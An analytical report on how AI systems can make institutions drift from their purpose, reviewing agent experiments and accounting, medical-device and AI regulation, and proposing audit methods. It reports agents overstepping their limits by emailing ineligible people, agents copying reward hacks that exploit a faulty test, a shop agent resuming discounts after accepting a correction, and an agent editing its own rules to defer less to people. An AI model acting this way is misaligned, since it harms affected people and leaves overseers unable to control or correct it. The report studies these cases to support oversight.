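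In half of the runs, the agent's instructions listed the three conditions for receiving the email. In the other half, the instructions said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting.

| | Conditions stated | Conditions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 15 | 15 |
| Runs in which the agent searched beyond the eligible group | 15 | 15 |
| Runs in which it emailed ineligible people | 4 | 13 |
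| Most people emailed in one run | 31 | 220 |

The paper's abstract gives 2 runs in 15 for the stated conditions, but that figure comes from a milder version with three complaints. The abstract also reports that 94 per cent of the 220 recipients had no demonstrable consent to marketing, but the paper's own count is 131, or 60 per cent. The 94 per cent figure is consistent with the share who were ineligible for any reason.

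The agent chose the wrong recipients, but each email was accurate and well written, so a compliance officer who reviewed them one by one would have found nothing wrong. The agent's searches gave a much earlier signal than its emails did. It widened its search in all 30 runs and contacted ineligible people in 17.

The firm's records affected which limit the agent gave up. In this database, the agent dropped the professional-investor condition, which raised the pool from 14 to 94 people, and kept the consent condition. In a second database, dropping the professional-investor condition would have raised the pool only from 8 to 19. There the agent dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs, which raised the pool to 140. Voroshilov concludes that the legal weight of a condition played no part. That seems too strong, because in the first database the agent kept the consent condition even though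 dropping it would also have raised the pool to 140. Either way, two offices that use the same agent could drift in different directions.

He then added four controls: repeating the purpose at every turn, blocking searches outside it, checking each email before it went out, and keeping a log. With all four in place, the agent contacted no ineligible person in 15 runs. With only the log and the email check, the agent tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. The log did not change the agent's behaviour, but without it the firm would have had no record of the searches.

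The result calls for caution because the firm is fictional, Voroshilov scored the runs himself, and he has a commercial interest in advice of this kind. No condition combined the vague instructions with an undemanding manager, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of vagueness and pressure. A purpose is also easier to state when it amounts to a list of 14 people. If the benefits system's instructions included "pay everyone who is eligible", a reasonable reading of them would still let the system shorten a deadline by two days.

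### Cheating that spreads between agents

An office may use many agents that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on such groups, with 20,111 agents in total. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told the agent to stop and report a task it could not complete. Most experiments used one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

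| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94–96% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In some other experiments, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. But Vaid also changed only the label on an identical cheat, and agents copied it far more often when the label read "accepted". Agents could learn the method from the cheat under either label, so the "accepted" label seems to have made them treat it as permitted. NASA's acceptance of damaged O-rings had a similar effect on its later reviews.

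In new teams, where the record was empty and gave agents no bad example to follow, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. People writing instructions for an office's AI system might easily include a similar sentence to be helpful.

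In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three more rounds. The share was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent were cheating by the end. In a separate experiment with teams, the timing of the warning made a large difference. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about a cheat the system had already accepted.

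The habit did not always last. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to that of the comparison group. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. These results give an office replacing its AI system a modest reason to hand over short notes instead of the full record, though nobody has tested that with administrative work.

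Results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in these experiments, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in a study Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results don't settle which company's models are safest.

All these agents broke a rule they could see, whereas the benefits office's adjustments break no rule. Permitted changes might spread even more easily, since no rule forbids an agent from copying them, but the experiments do not test this.

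### A shop run by an AI agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. Customers persuaded it to issue discount codes, which other customers then used too. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave some goods away.

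These changes moved the shop towards whatever the customer wanted and away from profit. A customer questioned one of them, asking why the shop gave employees a 25 per cent discount when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anyone who had checked only that the agent accepted the correction would have thought the problem was solved. The shop's falling net worth was a more reliable sign of the problem, because the owner could compare it with the opening balance at any time.

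A stranger change in the agent's behaviour was easier to catch. On 1 April the agent told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and employees challenged the claim the same morning.

The second phase, covered in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools, and added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But the chief executive also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue too. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. An auditor who tracked only discounts would have seen a large improvement and missed that much of the generosity had moved to refunds and store credits. Anthropic thinks the chief executive was a poor check partly because it ran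 on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots.

Loss-making weeks nevertheless became rare, and the business moved back towards its purpose. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that people imposed, which required the agent to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

People still had to catch the other mistakes. One employee pointed out that an onion contract the agents were about to make was illegal under a 1958 law. The shopkeeper agent also held a vote to choose a name for the chief executive. An employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". The agent announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. This was a small case of conversion, and the project's overseers reversed it.

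Conditions for detection were unusually good because the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed looking for faults. But they gradually stopped testing the agent as the shop became a normal part of office life, and Anthropic brought in Wall Street Journal reporters to resume the testing. Claimants at a benefits office have less time for experiments, and nobody would bring in new testers when they lost interest.

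Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, had a wider network by then. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, six language models and more than 500 users. The company monitors how well the agents do their work and whether they misbehave, for instance by deceiving customers. A reasonable policy whose effect slowly changes would not clearly count as poor work or misbehavior.

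In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna controls hiring, stock, prices and supplier relations, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). It also wrote a staff attendance policy and then lost track of it. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna gave warnings and arranged training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually noticed and told the agent to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

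The problem was plain in the attendance records, but comparing old and new rulebooks would not have revealed it because the policy's text had not changed. Practice had become more lenient, as it had in the office shop. Luna's own account of the business would not have helped much either. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the opening, the agent describes growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club, but by August the shop had still not made a profit.

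Staff at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm noticed the AI agent's mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odd purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. These errors had no common direction and were easy to display, but a gradual change, such as a form becoming slightly longer, would be hard to show this way. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs now runs its shops and cafés with teams of agents, so a bad practice could also pass from one agent to another without any barista seeing it.

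### An agent that edited its own instructions

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent that could edit the file setting out its character and rules. Over 30 days, the agent changed the file 12 times and its human operator changed it twice. The agent deleted the phrase "eager to please", gave itself the right to push back against human instructions and rewrote its rules on compliance. At least the first two of these changes point the same way, towards less deference to people.

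This single case rests on the agent's own report, so it cannot show how often such things happen, but it is the closest of these examples to an AI system making process adjustments to the rules it works under. The agent noticed the overall change by running a command that lists the differences between two stored versions of a file, but could not tell whether the result was "growth or drift". The operator had apparently not noticed, despite editing the same file twice that month.

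The stored first version made the comparison possible, but answering the agent's question would require knowing what the operator wanted the agent to be and whether the operator had agreed to the changes. An institution with a written purpose is in a better position, provided the AI system cannot edit the document that contains it.

### An experiment on a whole office

Most of these tests follow one agent through a single task. The fund manager's 30 quarters represent seven and a half years, but nobody resigns, no law changes and the agent cannot alter the fund's procedures. The shop trials ran longer and did let agents change policies, but they had no control group. None of the studies follows an institution for years or measures how long a supervisor takes to notice a cumulative change.

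A simulated benefits office could fill much of that gap. Researchers would create 100,000 claimants with known circumstances, so that they always knew exactly what share of eligible people the office paid. An AI system would make five adjustments a week for three simulated years, 780 in all, under one of four arrangements:

- The procedures stay frozen, which measures drift by neglect as wages and prices rise.
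- A computer picks adjustments at random from a list of plausible ones.
- The AI system chooses them, with instructions only to shorten processing times.
- The AI system has the same target, and its instructions also state the purpose in the statute.

The random arrangement matters because the share will move somewhat by chance. If each adjustment is equally likely to raise or lower the share by 0.02 points, the share will typically move about 0.6 points over three years. With 20 runs of each arrangement, researchers could probably detect a lean as small as 52 per cent of adjustments lowering the share and 48 per cent raising it, as long as real adjustments were about as uniform as these.

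In some runs, a new AI system would take over each year. Half of the new systems would receive the full record of past decisions, and half would receive only the statute and the current rules. This would test inherited drift in an office instead of a fund. Human supervisors would approve or reject every adjustment. Some would see each adjustment beside the previous version, and others would see it beside the original. Reading 780 notes at five minutes each takes 65 hours, so one supervisor could finish a run in about two working weeks. The researchers would record whether and when each supervisor objected to the overall direction, and how often supervisors objected when nothing was declining. They would also have to watch for agents that recognise a test and behave differently. Menon and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their transcripts.

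The simulated claimants would be the weakest part. The results would depend heavily on how many of them researchers assume will give up when a form requires a third bank statement. Researchers could estimate that number from past changes to real forms. Two weeks of reading also leaves out staff turnover and forgetting, which are common in real agencies.

An agency could study gradual changes to its procedures without risk to claimants by letting an AI system adjust a copy of them for three years while staff decided real claims under the originals. Each month, the agency would run the same claims through both versions. The comparison would show which claims the adjusted procedures would have refused, but it would miss people whom a longer form would have discouraged from applying, because real applicants would have seen only the original form.

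## How accounting, medical device and AI rules treat accumulated changes

Nobody has run that trial, but accountants and medical device makers have dealt with accumulated small changes for decades, and their regulators have specified which earlier state to compare the current one with. Lawmakers have begun to set similar rules for AI systems.

### Accounting errors that build up

A company's income statement covers one year, while its balance sheet lists what it owns and owes on a single day. An error that recurs every year can therefore look small on the income statement but large on the balance sheet, where it adds up. Companies customarily measured such errors by one of two methods, according to Compliance Week, and the finance magazine CFO reports that this practice lasted some 70 years.

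*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), issued by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, told companies to measure accounting errors using two methods. Its main example is a company that has recorded $20 too much in expenses every year for five years, so its balance sheet now shows $100 of debt that does not exist. The "rollover" method measures only the error that arose this year, $20. The "iron curtain" method measures the full correction the balance sheet needs today, $100. The company had used the rollover method and judged each year's error immaterial, meaning too small to influence a reasonable person relying on the accounts.

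Suppose an error of $50 would be material for this company. The SEC staff set no figure and expect companies to weigh factors besides size. The last row adds a sixth year in which the company removes the false debt and makes no new error.

| Year | Rollover | Iron curtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $60 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 |
| 6, after the correction | $100 | $0 |

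The rollover method is a rolling comparison, and it would never flag the error while the error was building up. The iron curtain method flags it in year 3. In year 6, the balance sheet is right again but that year's expenses are $100 too low, and only the rollover method detects this. Under the bulletin, a company must adjust its accounts if the error is material by either method.

The SEC staff had seen companies let an error grow until removing it in one year would have distorted that year's income. Some of these companies concluded that the error should stay on the balance sheet forever. The staff said that a company in this position should correct the earlier years' statements too, even though the error in each of those years was immaterial. If an institution has drifted for a decade, someone could easily make the same argument as these companies, that going back would now be too disruptive.

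They also let a company that had properly applied its old method correct the accumulated errors through its opening balance in the first year, without restating earlier accounts. The company had to disclose the amount of each error, when and how it arose, and that it had previously been considered immaterial. H.B. Fuller did this, and its net adjustment of only $351,000 had several parts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *From AAO Weblog* (2007). Listing each error separately matters because errors in opposite directions can leave a small total.

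Those disclosures are decent evidence that errors had built up under the old practice, but not that the bulletin stopped new ones. More than two years later, a partner at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers told Compliance Week that there were still many questions about how to correct errors. The company makes the first judgement, and an outside auditor then reviews it.

The bulletin applies to errors, not to changes in estimates, a distinction similar to the one between drift and reform. A company that slightly lowers its forecast of unpaid bills every year, each time for a sensible reason, has made no errors to add up. American auditing standards address this separately by having auditors check whether individually reasonable estimates lean in the same direction in a way that suggests bias. That check fits the benefits office better than the bulletin does, because the office's supervisor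 would find no error in any of the five weekly adjustments.

### The version a changed device is compared with

Many medical devices reach the American market through a submission called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Manufacturers keep changing devices after clearance, and they need a new submission if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or greatly alters its intended use.

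FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends comparing every changed device with the "original device", which is usually the version in the most recently cleared 510(k). If a manufacturer instead compared each version with the one just before it, it could avoid ever reaching that threshold. The manufacturer may make any number of changes without a submission until their cumulative effect crosses the threshold, at which point it should submit one. It should also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together.

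If the manufacturer decides that no submission is necessary, it records its reasons and keeps selling the device. FDA investigators can ask to see the records, but nobody at the agency reviews the decision in advance, so the quality of the comparison depends on the manufacturer's judgement. The document is also guidance, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the underlying regulation.

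Manufacturers have disputed where the threshold lies. When FDA tried to update its earlier guidance in 2011, they objected that the new version would hugely increase the number of submissions, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the draft by law (the law firm Sidley, 2017). FDA finished a replacement in 2017 and said it was not meant to change policy significantly. An agency that wants stricter rules on its own accumulated adjustments should probably expect similar complaints about paperwork.

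The reference point also moves, because each new clearance creates a new original device, and a cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and two colleagues traced the chain of equivalence claims behind the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010, through 95 devices and more than five decades. That chain linked different products, whereas the 2017 guidance covers changes to a single product. Still, it is good evidence that a long series of acceptable comparisons can end far from where it started, even when a regulator reviews each one.

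### Approving changes in advance

The 510(k) process is awkward for AI software because a manufacturer may want to retrain a model every few months, and each retraining might need a submission. In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The plans are optional, according to FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). Any change outside the plan goes through the ordinary test.

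FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the planned changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether software or a person will implement them. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and informing users. It sets the pass mark in advance, and the manufacturer records and abandons any change that fails, unless the cause turns out to lie outside the plan. The third weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The current version (2025) keeps these three parts.

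Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should also test each new version against both the original, unmodified device and the last modified version. The SEC staff decided on a similar approach to accounting errors.

FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes and expects the device to keep its intended use throughout. If software makes changes automatically, FDA suggests limiting how far they can go. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order.

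Congress added a protection against chains like the one behind the hip implant. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that wants to use a device with a change plan as a predicate must use the version FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. But if the device's manufacturer later obtains a new clearance for the changed device, that version can become a predicate. At that point, FDA expects a summary of the changes made under the plan but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

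The plans are too new to have much of a track record. They would help a public agency mainly by having someone with authority consider the whole range of changes before the first one happens, whereas the supervisor in the benefits office sees them one by one. The main difficulty is that the agency would have to say in advance what it might want to change.

### Substantial modification in the European Union's AI Act

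The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, policing and access to essential services, such as systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. Before such a system goes into use, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, providers do this assessment themselves.

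Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Anyone else who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in the initial assessment do not count as substantial, much like changes covered by FDA's plans. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start, because the changes they foresee do not require a new assessment.

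CERRE's hypothetical cases show how hard it is to decide which changes to an AI system are substantial modifications. In one, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants, and its staff lower the shortlist cut-off through a settings page supplied by the vendor. They have changed no code or training data, but the risks to applicants may be different. It is an open question whether this counts as a substantial modification, and the same question would arise if a benefits office lowered its fraud threshold from 80 to 79.

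In another case, a hospital has four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people and falls within the vendor's planned changes. The scores now mean something slightly different from the ones used to test the alarm system, so that system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Each vendor could truthfully report no substantial modification to its own system. Someone would have to track patients' results across the whole pathway to notice the problem.

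The AI Act does not make clear whether many minor modifications can add up to a substantial one. Its definition refers to the initial assessment, which is a fixed reference, so one could argue that the fiftieth update is substantial if the system has by then moved outside what the provider assessed. But the definition refers to "a change" and, unlike FDA's guidance, includes no instruction to add changes up. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the European Commission's body for implementing the Act, consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has "cumulatively amounted to a substantial modification". This suggestion would be unnecessary if the Act already clearly required such a check. CERRE also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the regime, and that the periodic check would have to justify its cost. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the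 members that gave the project support or input, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the content.

Post-market monitoring could fill part of the gap. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still meets the requirements. An agency using the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks. Gradual decline could show up in this data even if no single update caused it. But the provider is checking for compliance, and a system can remain compliant while the office using it becomes harder to deal with.

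None of these duties applies to high-risk systems at the end of 2026. The original deadline for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 and set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise assessments. Rules on general-purpose models already apply, as do several duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but these have little bearing on accumulated changes.

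Under the transition rules, a high-risk system already in service when the duties begin will generally come under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An operator that wanted to avoid the Act could therefore install a system in November 2027 and then alter it gradually. Nobody yet knows whether operators will do this, or whether authorities would treat the alterations as one significant change. Mayer Brown also finds it unclear whether the delay extends to public authorities, the operators that matter most here.

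As adopted in 2024, the Act contains one duty that comes closer to covering an institution's procedures. Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk system, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and describe the processes in which it will use the system. It must update the description if it goes out of date. An agency could use these descriptions to trace how its processes had changed, but only if it kept the old versions instead of overwriting them.

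### American rules for federal agencies' own AI

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum safeguards for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot comply is supposed to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

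The memorandum also requires continuing monitoring, which should be able to detect changes to the AI system, its data and the setting in which staff use it. Monitoring the setting is valuable because it could reveal drift by neglect, such as an income threshold that has not kept up with wages. But the memorandum does not set an earlier version as the standard for comparison or limit cumulative change, so an agency could comply with a series of reviews that each measure change only since the previous review.

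The agency that runs the system also monitors it. The impact assessment must state the AI's intended purpose and include an independent review, though the reviewer can come from within the agency. The memorandum does not cover state offices, so it would not have applied to a system like Michigan's MiDAS, even though the federal government oversees unemployment insurance.

### Accounts, products and AI systems

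| Rule | Reference point | What triggers action | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC staff bulletin | This year's correct income and the correct year-end balance | An error that is material by either measure | The company |
| FDA guidance on device changes | Usually the version FDA most recently cleared | A cumulative effect that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | The manufacturer |
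| FDA change control plans | The original version and the last modified one | A change that fails its test or falls outside the plan | The manufacturer, once FDA has approved the plan |
| EU substantial modification, from December 2027 at the earliest | The initial conformity assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose | The provider, or whoever makes the change |
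| EU post-market monitoring, from December 2027 at the earliest | The Act's requirements | Signs that the system no longer complies | The provider |
| US memorandum on agencies' AI | No particular version | Harm to performance, security or people's rights | The agency |

In every row, an organisation with a stake in the result makes the first check. Accounting does the most to offset this conflict of interest, because an outside auditor examines a listed company's accounts every year whether or not the company reports a problem. If a device manufacturer wrongly decides that its changes are minor, FDA may not question the decision until an inspection or an injury.

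The European and American AI rules are also written mainly for systems that help decide individual cases. They would probably cover software that scores claims for fraud at a European agency or an American federal one. The AI system in the invented benefits office mostly makes decisions about deadlines, forms and queues. A lawyer could argue that it never assesses anybody's eligibility and that its output is not the principal basis for any decision about a claimant. If that argument succeeded, the strictest rules would cover the fraud-scoring software but not the system that changes the office's procedures.

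The office could comply fully with all of these rules without anyone checking whether it still serves its purpose. Suppose the share of eligible people it pays falls from 90 to 75 per cent over three years. Its accounts can still be correct, because they don't count unpaid supplements as spending, and the lower spending may look like good management. Its scoring software can be as accurate as when it was approved, and every change to the software can fall within an authorised plan. An accountant checks whether the figures are true, a device regulator whether the product is safe and effective, and an AI regulator whether the system meets its requirements. None of these checks would show that 15,000 of every 100,000 eligible people had lost their supplement.

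## How to audit an institution against its purpose

To reveal such a loss, an audit would have to start from the statute and keep measuring the office against it. Accountants, engineers and political scientists already use most of the steps in this procedure, but nobody seems to have published a trial that combines them. An agency that adopted the whole procedure would therefore also be testing whether it works.

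### Testable statements of purpose

The statute requires the invented benefits office to pay an income supplement to everyone who is eligible. No office manages that completely, so somebody has to decide what level of success to start from and how far the office may fall below it. Four statements might be enough:

| Statement | Level on 1 January 2027 | Limit | Who may amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
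| Share of eligible people the office pays | 90% | 88% | Legislature |
| Share of eligible applicants it pays within 30 days | 85% | 80% | Minister, by published order |
| Share of spending that goes to ineligible people | 4% | 5% | Minister, by published order |
| Gap in the share paid between people with and without a fixed address | 3 points | 5 points | Legislature |

The fourth statement protects a group too small to affect the overall share much. If 2 per cent of eligible people have no fixed address, and the share of them who get the supplement falls from 87 to 50 per cent, the overall share falls by only 0.7 percentage points.

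Without a written statement of the institution's purpose, a reviewer can only check its procedures against each other. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where an AI reviewer that sees only the code checks it against itself rather than against what people wanted it to do.

People disagree about what an institution is for. One minister may think the office exists to relieve hardship, and the next may think it exists to do so as cheaply as possible. The table cannot settle that disagreement, but somebody has to choose in order to fill it in, and the table records who chose and when. Opponents can then argue in the legislature about whether 90 per cent is right, which is easier than arguing about whether the office has drifted from its purpose. Where a statute has two conflicting aims, the auditor should report on both. If an office cut wrongful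 payments from 4 to 3 per cent but lost five percentage points of coverage, the auditor can describe that trade-off but has no authority to approve it.

The more serious difficulty is that whoever drafts the statements can weaken the purpose from the start by choosing easy ones. The body with authority over the purpose should therefore adopt the statements itself. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Nicholas Caputo, 2025) discusses a rough precedent in American law. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. Caputo suggests setting similar limits on AI systems that help to govern AI, and letting the public comment, because people affected by a decision often know things that the experts do not. For example, claimants could have told the benefits office that someone sleeping on friends' sofas seldom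 has three months of bank statements to hand.

### A log of every adjustment

The AI system should enter each process adjustment in a log before the change takes effect. An entry for the shorter time limit might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Time limit for sending documents: from 28 days to 26 |
| Reason | Reduces average processing time |
| Evidence | Of 2,140 people who replied between January and March, 96% did so within 14 days |
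| Left out of the evidence | 310 people who did not reply |
| Expected effect on the share paid | Between zero and 0.02 points lower |
| Approver | Duty supervisor |
| How to undo it | Restore 28 days and reopen claims that the office closed on day 26 or 27 |

The fourth row matters most here, because a shorter deadline is most likely to hurt the people who did not reply. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) similarly recommends that every record an audit relies on state whether the observation was complete, which population it came from and what the observer excluded. In one of its examples, a service that monitored public web addresses had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. A digital signature can prove that nobody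 altered such a record, but not that the software read the whole page.

The log also has to cover new readings of old rules, or conversion will leave no entry.

An auditor cannot check the predictions one by one, because an effect of 0.02 points is too small to measure, but she can add them up. If the predictions in a year's 260 entries add up to a fall of 0.3 points and the share falls by 5.2 points, either many of the predictions were too optimistic or something outside the office changed, and both possibilities deserve investigation.

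The reasons in the log are less useful than they look. American courts expect an agency to give its true reasons for a decision, not plausible ones it thought of later, and Caputo would hold AI systems to a similar standard. But a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any change. The log may also change how people behave. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* argues that an audit trail shapes the dispositions of people in an organisation as well as producing accounts that auditors can check. A supervisor who knows that auditors will read her notes may come to prefer changes that are easy to document. An auditor should probably treat the stated reasons as leads and base her conclusions on other evidence.

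### A limit on accumulated change

The supervisor can approve single adjustments, but their total needs a limit that she cannot waive. The table of statements already sets a limit for outcomes, and a cumulative-sum test can warn of a decline before the office reaches it. But outcomes take time to appear, so the office also needs limits on its settings. For example, the rules might let the office move the time limit no more than four days from the authorised 28 and demand no more than two documents beyond the original list.

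When the office reaches a limit, the AI system should stop making adjustments of that kind until the body named in the table decides. That body can order a return to the old state or authorise the new one, which then becomes the dated reference. If it does nothing, the old settings should come back. Otherwise anyone who likes the change could preserve it by keeping the decision off the agenda, as American employers did with the clause that protected their health plans. Caputo suggests that a person should sign off on "huge shifts" in how an AI system allocates resources. In the benefits office that rule would have to apply to the total change, since the office never makes a huge shift in one step.

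Good adaptation can look just like drift. An office that ignored a recession or a wave of organised fraud would fail, and a limit on accumulated change will sometimes delay a useful response, though there are ways to reduce the harm. If the office moves most of its work online and pays 92 per cent of eligible people as a result, only the limits on settings apply, and a minister could renew those quickly. If new checks stop fraud but also turn away eligible people, somebody with authority ought to accept that trade-off openly. For emergencies, the rules could let the office exceed a limit for 90 days, after which the change lapses unless the responsible body adopts it. New York's fraud tools began as an emergency measure and became permanent, and an expiry date would at least have made someone decide whether to keep them.

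The limits shouldn't be too tight, either. A minister who receives a request every week will soon approve them much as the supervisor does.

### The replay test

Before the AI system makes its first adjustment, the office stores 500 decided claims, half of which it paid and half of which it refused. Each file contains everything the claimant sent and the date each item arrived. The people responsible for the purpose confirm that the original decisions were right. Two years later, an auditor runs all 500 claims through the current procedures. The office would now decide 31 of them differently, refusing 26 that it once paid and paying 5 that it once refused.

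A manager could describe this as 94 per cent agreement. But if the changes favoured neither side, each of the 31 would be like the toss of a coin, and a split as uneven as 26 to 5 would be very rare. The sign test calculates how rare. C(31, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 31, and doubling the result allows for an equally uneven split the other way:

p = 2 × [C(31, 0) + C(31, 1) + … + C(31, 5)] / 2³¹ = 2 × 206,368 / 2,147,483,648 ≈ 0.0002

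The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. If 62 decisions had changed, 31 each way, the count would be twice as high, but there would be no sign of a shift in either direction. That office might be erratic, which is also a fault, but its errors would not add up to drift.

The comparison with a coin works only because the store contains equal numbers of paid and refused claims. If 400 of the 500 claims had originally been paid, random errors would affect paid claims four times as often as refused ones, and 26 or more of 31 errors would go against claimants in about 39 per cent of replays.

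The sample contains equal numbers of paid and refused claims, which distorts the size of the effect, so the auditor has to correct for it. The office would now refuse 26 of the 250 claims it once paid (10.4 per cent) and pay 5 of the 250 it once refused (2 per cent). If it used to pay 80 per cent of all claims, today's procedures would pay about 72 per cent of the same claims (0.8 × 89.6 + 0.2 × 2). A change in 6 per cent of the stored decisions therefore corresponds to a drop of about eight percentage points in the share of claims paid.

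Some of these changes may not be drift. Suppose the legislature has lowered the amount of savings a claimant may have, and 11 of the 26 new refusals result from that lawful reform. The remaining split is 15 to 5 (p is about 0.04), which is much weaker evidence of drift than the original split. To find such cases, the auditor can run the claims through the original procedures, updated only for the amended law, and compare the results with those from today's procedures. If she doesn't look equally hard for new laws that explain the five favourable changes, her corrections will bias the result.

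New facts also need separate treatment. If tax data now show that a claimant had undeclared income, the refusal corrects a mistake that the people who checked the store could not have known about. A small panel can read twenty files in full, without knowing which decision is the old one.

Replaying stored cases unchanged misses drift by neglect, in which a rule stays the same while conditions change. Suppose an office sends claimants who earn more than £200 a week to a slow queue for manual review. In ten years, a stored case with earnings of £160 a week will still fall below that threshold. But if wages rise by 3 per cent a year, someone in the same job will then earn £215 and go into the slow queue. The auditor should therefore replay each case twice, once as filed and once with the amounts updated.

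Some files will also lack items that the office did not require at the time. A claimant who sent two bank statements because the form called for two might not have been able to find a third. Treating the third as missing overstates the harm, and assuming she would have sent it understates it, so the auditor can do both and report the range. If a language model makes the decisions, it may also decide the same file differently on different days. Rerunning the stored files several times under the original procedures would show how many decisions change by chance.

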